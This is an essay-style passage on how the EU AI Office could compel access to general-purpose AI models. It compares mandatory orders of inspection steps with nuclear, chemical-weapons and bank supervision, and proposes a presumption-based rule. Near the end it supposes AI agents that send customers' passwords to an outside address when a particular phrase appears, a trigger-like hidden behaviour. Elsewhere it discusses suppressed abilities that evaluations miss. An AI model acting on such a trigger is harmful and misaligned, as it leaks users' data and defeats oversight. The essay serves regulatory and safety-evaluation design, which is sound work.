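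A July 2026 amendment makes it harder to read a power to impose daily penalties into Article 101. Article 75c lets the AI Office impose such penalties on companies whose AI systems it supervises, including to make them submit to an investigation. The maximum appears to be 5% of average daily income or turnover, though the wording is clumsy. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that would be about €1.4 million a day. Because legislators added this detailed rule for systems but left the rule for models unchanged, a court would probably conclude that the Commission can't impose daily penalties for refusing access to a model.

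The AI Office might try to get round this by investigating the provider's chatbot, which counts as a system. *Article 75a* lets the Office order access to a system and explanations of it, and inspect business premises in the EU. But the Office may use these powers only to supervise the system's compliance. If its aim were to learn about the model's systemic risk, the provider could accuse it of using one investigation as cover for another. The servers may also be outside the EU, where the Office couldn't inspect them under this article.

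### Going to court

A provider has two months to ask the General Court to annul an access decision. If it misses that deadline, it generally can't challenge the decision later in a case about the fine.

Suing doesn't suspend the decision, so a provider's safest course is usually to give access under protest while the case runs. In competition cases, the Commission can't use evidence it obtained under a decision that the courts later annul, and the same should apply here. This protects a provider well if the Office runs a fine-tuning test, because the Office can discard the results. It offers much less protection if the Office takes a copy of the weights, because annulling the decision won't recover a copy that has been stolen. A provider told to hand over a copy therefore has a much stronger reason to seek a suspension before complying.

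If the provider refuses and the Commission fines it, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Challenging the amount could therefore leave the provider with a larger fine.

### Whether a refusal counts as evidence

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disagreements. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, which are less harsh than the phrase suggests. Under these standards, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't report that the accounts are false.

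A refusal is evidence of a dangerous ability only if providers whose models have the ability refuse more often than others do. Suppose 60% of them would refuse, against 30% of the rest. A refusal would then raise the Office's estimate from 4.5% to 8.6%, and the threshold for escalating would fall to about €77 million. The refusal would strengthen the case for escalating, but the model would still probably not have the ability. The estimate wouldn't change if providers refused only to protect trade secrets, or if the provider didn't know about the ability, which is quite possible when training has suppressed it.

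The law also suggests that a refusal should not count as evidence of an infringement. The Commission has to prove an infringement before it can fine a company, and the Act treats a refusal as a separate failure with its own fine. When EU legislators want silence to count against a company, they tend to say so. For example, the anti-dumping rules let the Commission decide on the "facts available" when an exporter doesn't cooperate. The implementing regulation does something similar on a minor point, letting the Commission treat a document as not confidential if the company doesn't explain why it is. There is no similar rule for refusing access to a model.

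The AI Office could still decline to rely on a claim that the provider won't let it check. In the virus case, it could report that it found no dangerous answers through the API and couldn't confirm that the knowledge was gone. It could cite that uncertainty as one reason to request restrictions on the model under Article 93, but it shouldn't report that the model can help make a virus.

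## Arguments for and against a mandatory order of steps

In the virus example, the AI Office read the provider's documents and tested the model through an API before asking to fine-tune it. The AI Act didn't require this order. Legislators could make it mandatory by adding an exhaustion condition for general-purpose models, like the one that already protects the source code of high-risk systems. Providers would then know that no regulator could look inside a model until lighter methods had failed, but the regulator would sometimes have to run tests it knew to be useless.

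### What industry and the Future of Life Institute want

In April 2026 CCIA Europe proposed a three-stage order in which the Commission would start with documents and other information. If these weren't enough, it would test the model through an API, which should be the "preferred method" for safety evaluations. It would turn to "further" means, which risk exposing extremely sensitive trade secrets, only after that. The association also wanted the implementing regulation to state that "model access is only a measure of last resort". Taken literally, that would make API tests a last resort too, since they are a form of model access.

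CCIA Europe based its proposal for a mandatory order of steps on two provisions of the AI Act. The insufficiency condition in Article 92(1)(a) is a weak basis because, by CCIA Europe's own summary, the Commission can also act under that article to investigate systemic risks. The "strictly necessary" limit in Article 78(2) is a stronger basis, but more intrusive access may be strictly necessary from the first day. The European Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

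Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted the Commission to have broad powers because API tests alone can't identify some systemic risks. He also argued that listing weights, infrastructure and employee-level access in the regulation would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Commission may request. He added that outside evaluators typically can't examine a model's activations, gradients or weights, which reduces confidence in their findings.

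These are good reasons to give the Commission access to weights when it needs it, but not to start there, and Uuk doesn't suggest that it should. A law could grant every power on his list and still require the Commission to try an API first. The two sides therefore disagree less about the usual order than about whether it should be binding. A binding order could leave the public exposed to a hidden danger while the regulator works through the steps, but without one, providers might have to reveal secrets unnecessarily.

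### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory behind starting lightly comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a pyramid of enforcement. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

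Part of the argument comes from game theory. A company and its regulator deal with each other many times. Both do well if the company obeys and the regulator treats it gently, but the company is tempted to cheat and the regulator to punish. A regulator that plays "tit for tat" starts gently, gets tough when the company cheats, and forgives it when it complies again. Suppose hiding a problem saves a company €3 million once, and harsher treatment then costs it €1 million at every later meeting with the regulator. Hiding the problem pays only if the company expects fewer than three more meetings.

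A reasonable argument for starting with documents and API tests is that a provider has little reason to be open if regulators will demand its weights however open it has been.

The theory fits access less well than it fits penalties. Penalties respond to a company's conduct, while the access a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to find out. A fully cooperative provider's model may have a suppressed ability that the provider doesn't know about, and the regulator will still have to fine-tune the model to find it. Honest providers would also fight deep access if everyone regarded it as a punishment.

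Tit for tat also works only if the regulator notices the cheating. If it notices one hidden problem in five, the expected cost of hiding a problem falls to €0.2 million per meeting, and honesty is more profitable only if the provider expects more than 15 meetings.

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid doesn't require a regulator to exhaust lighter measures before using stronger ones. They thought a regulator could speak softly because it had severe sanctions in reserve, which they called the "benign big gun". If a mandatory order of steps stops the regulator from looking inside a model for two months, a provider that knows this has less to fear during that time. In later work, Braithwaite described starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that compelling reasons can override. The theory therefore supports a regulator choosing to start with lighter measures while its stronger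 powers remain available.

The AI Office has behaved this way so far. It began with the written requests that Mätzler describes, although no law required it to wait before asking for more.

### What a fixed order would protect

A fixed order would make inspections more predictable. A small provider can't keep engineers on standby for a fine-tuning test, and a fixed order would give it several weeks' warning. The existing rules give some of this protection, because an access decision has to name each item and set a deadline, but they don't set out when such a decision is likely. The regulator could publish a policy that does, without a rule that bars it from acting sooner.

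A fixed order would also protect secrets, because a lighter test can make a deeper one unnecessary and so remove a chance of a leak. However, a remote grey-box test can expose more than a supervised white-box test in a secure room, so a rigid order could require the regulator to run the riskier test first. Secrecy is a strong reason for regulators to take custody of the weights only as a last resort, but a much weaker reason to delay a supervised test at the provider.

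Industry also has reason to worry about speculative searches, in which inspectors keep looking until they find something to object to. Requiring lighter methods first can help the regulator say more exactly what it still needs to know. But a regulator can search speculatively at any level of access, for example by sending 200,000 API questions on every subject it can think of. Limiting each request to a stated purpose addresses this more directly than an order of steps does.

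The shortage of experts is a good reason to begin with simple checks. If a simple check takes one person two weeks and a deep evaluation takes one person half a year, the regulator could do 13 simple checks in the staff time needed for one deep evaluation. But a regulator with about 40 safety staff has little need for a law requiring this order, and a mandatory order would waste staff time when a simple check can't answer the question.

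### What a fixed order would cost

The most obvious drawback of a mandatory order is delay. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behaviour. If the document stage takes three weeks and the API test four, the regulator can't start fine-tuning until the eighth week, by which time the provider may have replaced the model. Supporters of a fixed order can reply that the law could set short deadlines and make the provider preserve the original version. That would keep the evidence intact, but it wouldn't protect people who use the model in the meantime.

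A fixed order would also create more grounds for legal dispute. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that the usefulness of the source code power will depend on when it applies. Under a similar rule for models, a provider could argue both that the access was unnecessary and that the AI Office hadn't done enough API testing first. It is hard to say how many prompts are enough, because someone can always think of another.

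Providers can already dispute in court whether a request is strictly necessary, and an exhaustion condition would add another ground that is easy to argue. Since a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend an access decision, much of the delay would come before anyone went to court, as cautious officials ran extra tests to build up their evidence.

Providers could also use a known order of steps to prepare for the later ones. During the API test, a provider could let its logs expire, retire an internal version, or tell its staff what to say. It could also fix the model, which the regulator would want if the fix is real. Requiring the provider to preserve logs and versions from the first day, along with a hash of the weights, would prevent most of the abuse. It wouldn't stop employees from agreeing on a story, so a regulator that needs candid interviews should hold them early.

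Lighter methods cannot answer some questions, such as whether a monitoring system records everything the company's AI agents do. This objection defeats a strict exhaustion condition, which requires the regulator to try all the lighter methods first, but not a milder one, which lets the regulator explain in writing why those methods would be insufficient.

The hardest problem with a mandatory order is that it can be circular. If the regulator may look inside a model only after an API test has given it grounds for suspicion, a hidden ability that the API test can't reveal will never trigger a closer look. In the invented figures for the virus model, the API test missed 40 of 100 dangerous models, and under such a rule all 40 would stay hidden however good the fine-tuning test was. Even if an exhaustion condition doesn't explicitly require suspicion, a provider will naturally argue that a clean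 result shows the API test was sufficient.

A regulator can avoid this circularity by showing that its API test is unreliable, rather than that a particular model is suspect. It could run the same test on open models with planted abilities and count how many it misses. It could also choose some models at random for a deeper test. If it fine-tuned one in five of the models with clean results, and fine-tuning revealed hidden problems 90% of the time, it would find only about seven of the 40 models that have them. But if a provider kept releasing models with the same hidden problem, the regulator would have about a 63% chance of finding it within five releases. The results would also let the regulator replace the invented estimates with a real one.

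A law that required regulators to have a specific reason to distrust the lighter tests of each model would rule out this kind of random check. This problem and the delay in emergencies are together the best reason to reject a strict requirement to exhaust lighter tests first.

### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced similar questions for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them.

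In a routine inspection under the standard agreement, inspectors visit agreed points at sites the country has declared, take measurements and compare them with the records. The limit on these inspections rises with the amount of nuclear material. A site with no more than five "effective kilograms", a unit that gives plutonium more weight than most uranium, gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger sites handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, other than reactors and sealed stores, the limit is 30√E person-days a year or 450, whichever is higher, where E is the number of effective kilograms. Such a site with 400 effective kilograms could therefore receive up to 600 person-days of routine inspection a year without being suspected of a violation.

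The IAEA can request a special inspection, with access to more places or information, if what it has learned from the country and from routine inspections "is not adequate". This resembles the milder kind of exhaustion condition. The agency must consult the country first, but if the matter is essential and urgent, its board can demand immediate action, even during a dispute between the two.

Since 1997 countries have also been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors "complementary access" to further places, usually with 24 hours' notice. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from an American national laboratory, includes the rule that the agency may not check a country's information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors must select what they visit. When they want to resolve an inconsistency, they normally let the country explain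 it first, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. This makes the lighter step the default, with a stated exception.

North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that the country had declared separating plutonium from spent fuel in a single campaign in 1990, but that samples suggested several campaigns. Waste from two undeclared sites might have resolved the discrepancy. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials see one of the sites, which appeared to be a one-storey building, but satellite pictures later showed a hidden lower storey. Other pictures taken that autumn showed the second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

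The agency raised the two sites with North Korea's atomic energy minister at a meeting that began on 30 November. It asked for an informal visit, which it thought would be more acceptable than a special inspection. It formally requested one ten weeks later, on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its agreement. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the country hastily unloaded its reactor's fuel in May 1994, in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The agency has never been able to verify the original declaration. North Korea reportedly carried out a nuclear test in October 2006.

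The dates don't quite support reading this case as a warning against going slowly. The agency lost ten weeks to the informal approach, but North Korea had already begun to cover the second site. The fuel remained in the reactor for more than a year after the refusal, so an earlier formal request would probably have been refused too and saved little evidence. The lighter steps also helped the agency, because the mismatched samples gave its board a specific reason to act, and it did so without needing a vote. An AI regulator should learn from this case to secure evidence early and to have an effective response to a refusal.

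Officials can also become too embarrassed to use a power kept for extreme cases, because using it amounts to an accusation. Heinonen (2010), who had been in charge of the IAEA's inspections until earlier that year, criticised the agency's reluctance to request a special inspection in Syria. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, he argued that this reluctance challenged the agency's authority. If the law labelled model access a last resort, the AI Office might come to avoid it for the same reason.

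Even if the law doesn't require regulators to start with API tests, they could come to rely on them out of habit because the tests are convenient, even when they need deeper access to find the answer. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites, although its agreements allowed more, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Hans Blix, then its director general, later told the story of someone who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

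### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. Members should, whenever possible, first try to resolve their doubts through talks, but they may still demand an inspection without doing so. The treaty's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

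The timetable protects the evidence before anyone settles the details of access. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, and must let the inspectors in within 108 hours after they arrive.

Meanwhile, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see, under rules known as managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

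An AI regulator could adopt most of this. It could order a provider to preserve its logs and model versions within hours, then take a few days to agree on the conditions of a visit. In a test for dangerous virology knowledge, the provider could hide its training methods, and the inspectors could leave with only the test scores. Managed access therefore addresses much of CCIA Europe's concern about secrets without requiring the regulator to finish an API test first.

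The comparison has limits. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the timetable was not tested against a hostile host. Chemists can also test a sample for a named chemical and get a yes or no answer, but evaluators have no equally simple test of whether a model can help make a virus. AI inspectors will often need to follow up on odd results, which makes it harder to agree in advance on everything they will be allowed to see.

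### Bank examiners

Bank supervisors skip most of the steps. US law generally requires a full on-site examination of each federally insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller, well-run ones. The largest banks have teams of examiners all year. Examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs without suspecting it of wrongdoing. A bank can also show them a legally privileged document without losing that privilege against anyone else, so it has less reason to withhold the document.

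Standing access avoids both the delay and the circular problem, but examiners can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades while its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some of its reports and that the regulator had overlooked warning signs.

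More access also wouldn't fix a regulator's failure to act on problems it has already found. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure concluded that its supervisors had seen weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Banks accept these examiners in return for a licence and deposit insurance, but the AI Act doesn't require providers to have a licence to release a general-purpose model. Stolen weights might also endanger the wider public, whereas a stolen loan file can hurt only the bank and its customers. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest equivalent to bank examiners, although they work there by agreement.

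Permanent teams would also be expensive. Two inspectors at each of ten providers would take up half of the AI Office's safety staff.

### Four ways to write the rule

Under **strict exhaustion**, the regulator may demand deeper access only after it has tried all the lighter methods. Under a **presumption with stated exceptions**, it starts with the lighter methods unless it explains in writing why an exception applies. The exceptions could be an urgent danger, evidence that may disappear, a question the regulator can't answer with lighter methods, and a provider that has obstructed an earlier step.

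An **entry point set by risk** qualifies the most capable or widely used models for deep testing from the start. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose access in proportion to an audit's scope and the assurance it seeks, and Uuk suggested longer evaluations for complex and risky models. **Standing deep access** gives inspectors a permanent right to examine the provider's models and systems.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Error | Legal risk |
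|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict exhaustion | Slowest, even in an emergency | Fewest deep tests, though large API tests can leak too | Misses what lighter methods can't reveal | Disputes over whether the regulator has done enough |
| Presumption with exceptions | Fast if an exception applies | Deep tests only for recorded reasons | Depends on officials using the exceptions well | Disputes over the exceptions, which a court can check against the written reasons |
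| Entry point set by risk | Fast for models in the top tier | Exposes some providers with nothing to hide | Misses dangerous models in a lower tier | Disputes over classification |
| Standing deep access | Fastest where inspectors are in place | Most people see the most material | Fewest blind spots, but inspectors may grow too close to the company | Would need a new law in the EU, and is hard to justify as strictly necessary |

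By a rough estimate, standing access could carry a much higher risk of leaks than occasional deep tests. If each deep test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, as in the virus example, a regulator that runs four a year has about a 0.4% chance of causing one. If permanent inspectors at ten providers created as much exposure as ten tests a year at each provider, the yearly chance would be about 9.5%. That may be too pessimistic, because a regulator can vet a permanent team more carefully than a series of visitors. But the risk per equivalent test would have to be about 25 times lower to bring the yearly chance down to 0.4%.

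For the EU, the presumption seems the best of the four. It keeps the usual order that CCIA Europe wants and the powers that Uuk wants. The Commission could introduce it without amending the Act, by publishing guidelines that commit it to starting with the lighter steps and list the exceptions. Under *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a competition case, the Commission can't depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider could therefore hold the AI Office to them in court.

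The guidelines should also reserve a few supervised tests on the provider's computers for models chosen at random. But the Office should take a copy of a model's weights only after it has shown that no test at the provider would work.

### An urgent case

Suppose three businesses report on the same day that AI agents built on one company's model have sent customers' passwords to an outside address. All three had used the same unusual phrase in their instructions. The company deletes its logs after 30 days and plans to release a successor model in six weeks. The regulator needs the logs to see what happened, and it probably has to search the training data or fine-tune the model to find out whether the phrase triggers the behavior.

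Under strict exhaustion, the regulator might spend 10 working days on documents, 20 on an API test and 5 on a written finding that it can learn no more from either, a total of seven weeks. By then the provider has deleted the logs and released the model's successor, which may have the same fault. A separate power to preserve evidence would save the logs, but the regulator still couldn't read them until the eighth week.

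Under the presumption, the regulator orders the provider on the first day to preserve everything, and cites urgency and disappearing evidence in its access decision. It could be reading the logs within three working days and start fine-tuning within ten, while other staff try the phrase through the API. If a court later decides that the case wasn't urgent, the regulator may lose the right to use the results.

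If the model is in the top risk tier, the regulator can keep to the same timetable without proving urgency. But an older, cheaper model used by thousands of businesses might be in a lower tier, and the regulator would again need seven weeks. A risk-based law therefore needs a rule that moves a model to a higher tier after a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues similarly want serious incidents and new releases to trigger fresh reviews.

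Inspectors with standing access could open the logs that afternoon if the regulator has a resident team at the company. It may not have one there if it has placed teams only at the largest companies.

### A routine case

Suppose a provider makes a minor update to a chatbot. The provider says the chatbot still refuses at least 99% of dangerous requests, but its report leaves out the results for Finnish and Greek. There have been no incidents, and the only question is how the public product behaves.

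Strict exhaustion and the presumption lead to the same result. The regulator asks for the missing scores and sends 4,000 requests in each language through the API. If the claim holds, it closes the file after about five weeks without needing to see the weights.

An entry point set by risk could make this case worse. If the provider's model is in the top tier, officials might examine its internals just because they are allowed to, and both sides would spend weeks on a question that an API test can answer. The tier should set the deepest access the regulator may start with, but let it start with something lighter. With standing access, inspectors could run the test within days, but the regulator would be paying a permanent team for work it could have done from its own office.

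If a regulator handled 95 routine cases and five urgent ones in a year, the presumption would work the same way as strict exhaustion in the routine cases and save several weeks in each urgent one. But officials might start to call ordinary cases urgent. The AI Office could publish each year how often it used each exception and how often the deeper test found something the lighter one would have missed. If it kept claiming urgency and finding nothing extra, providers would have good evidence for a stricter rule.
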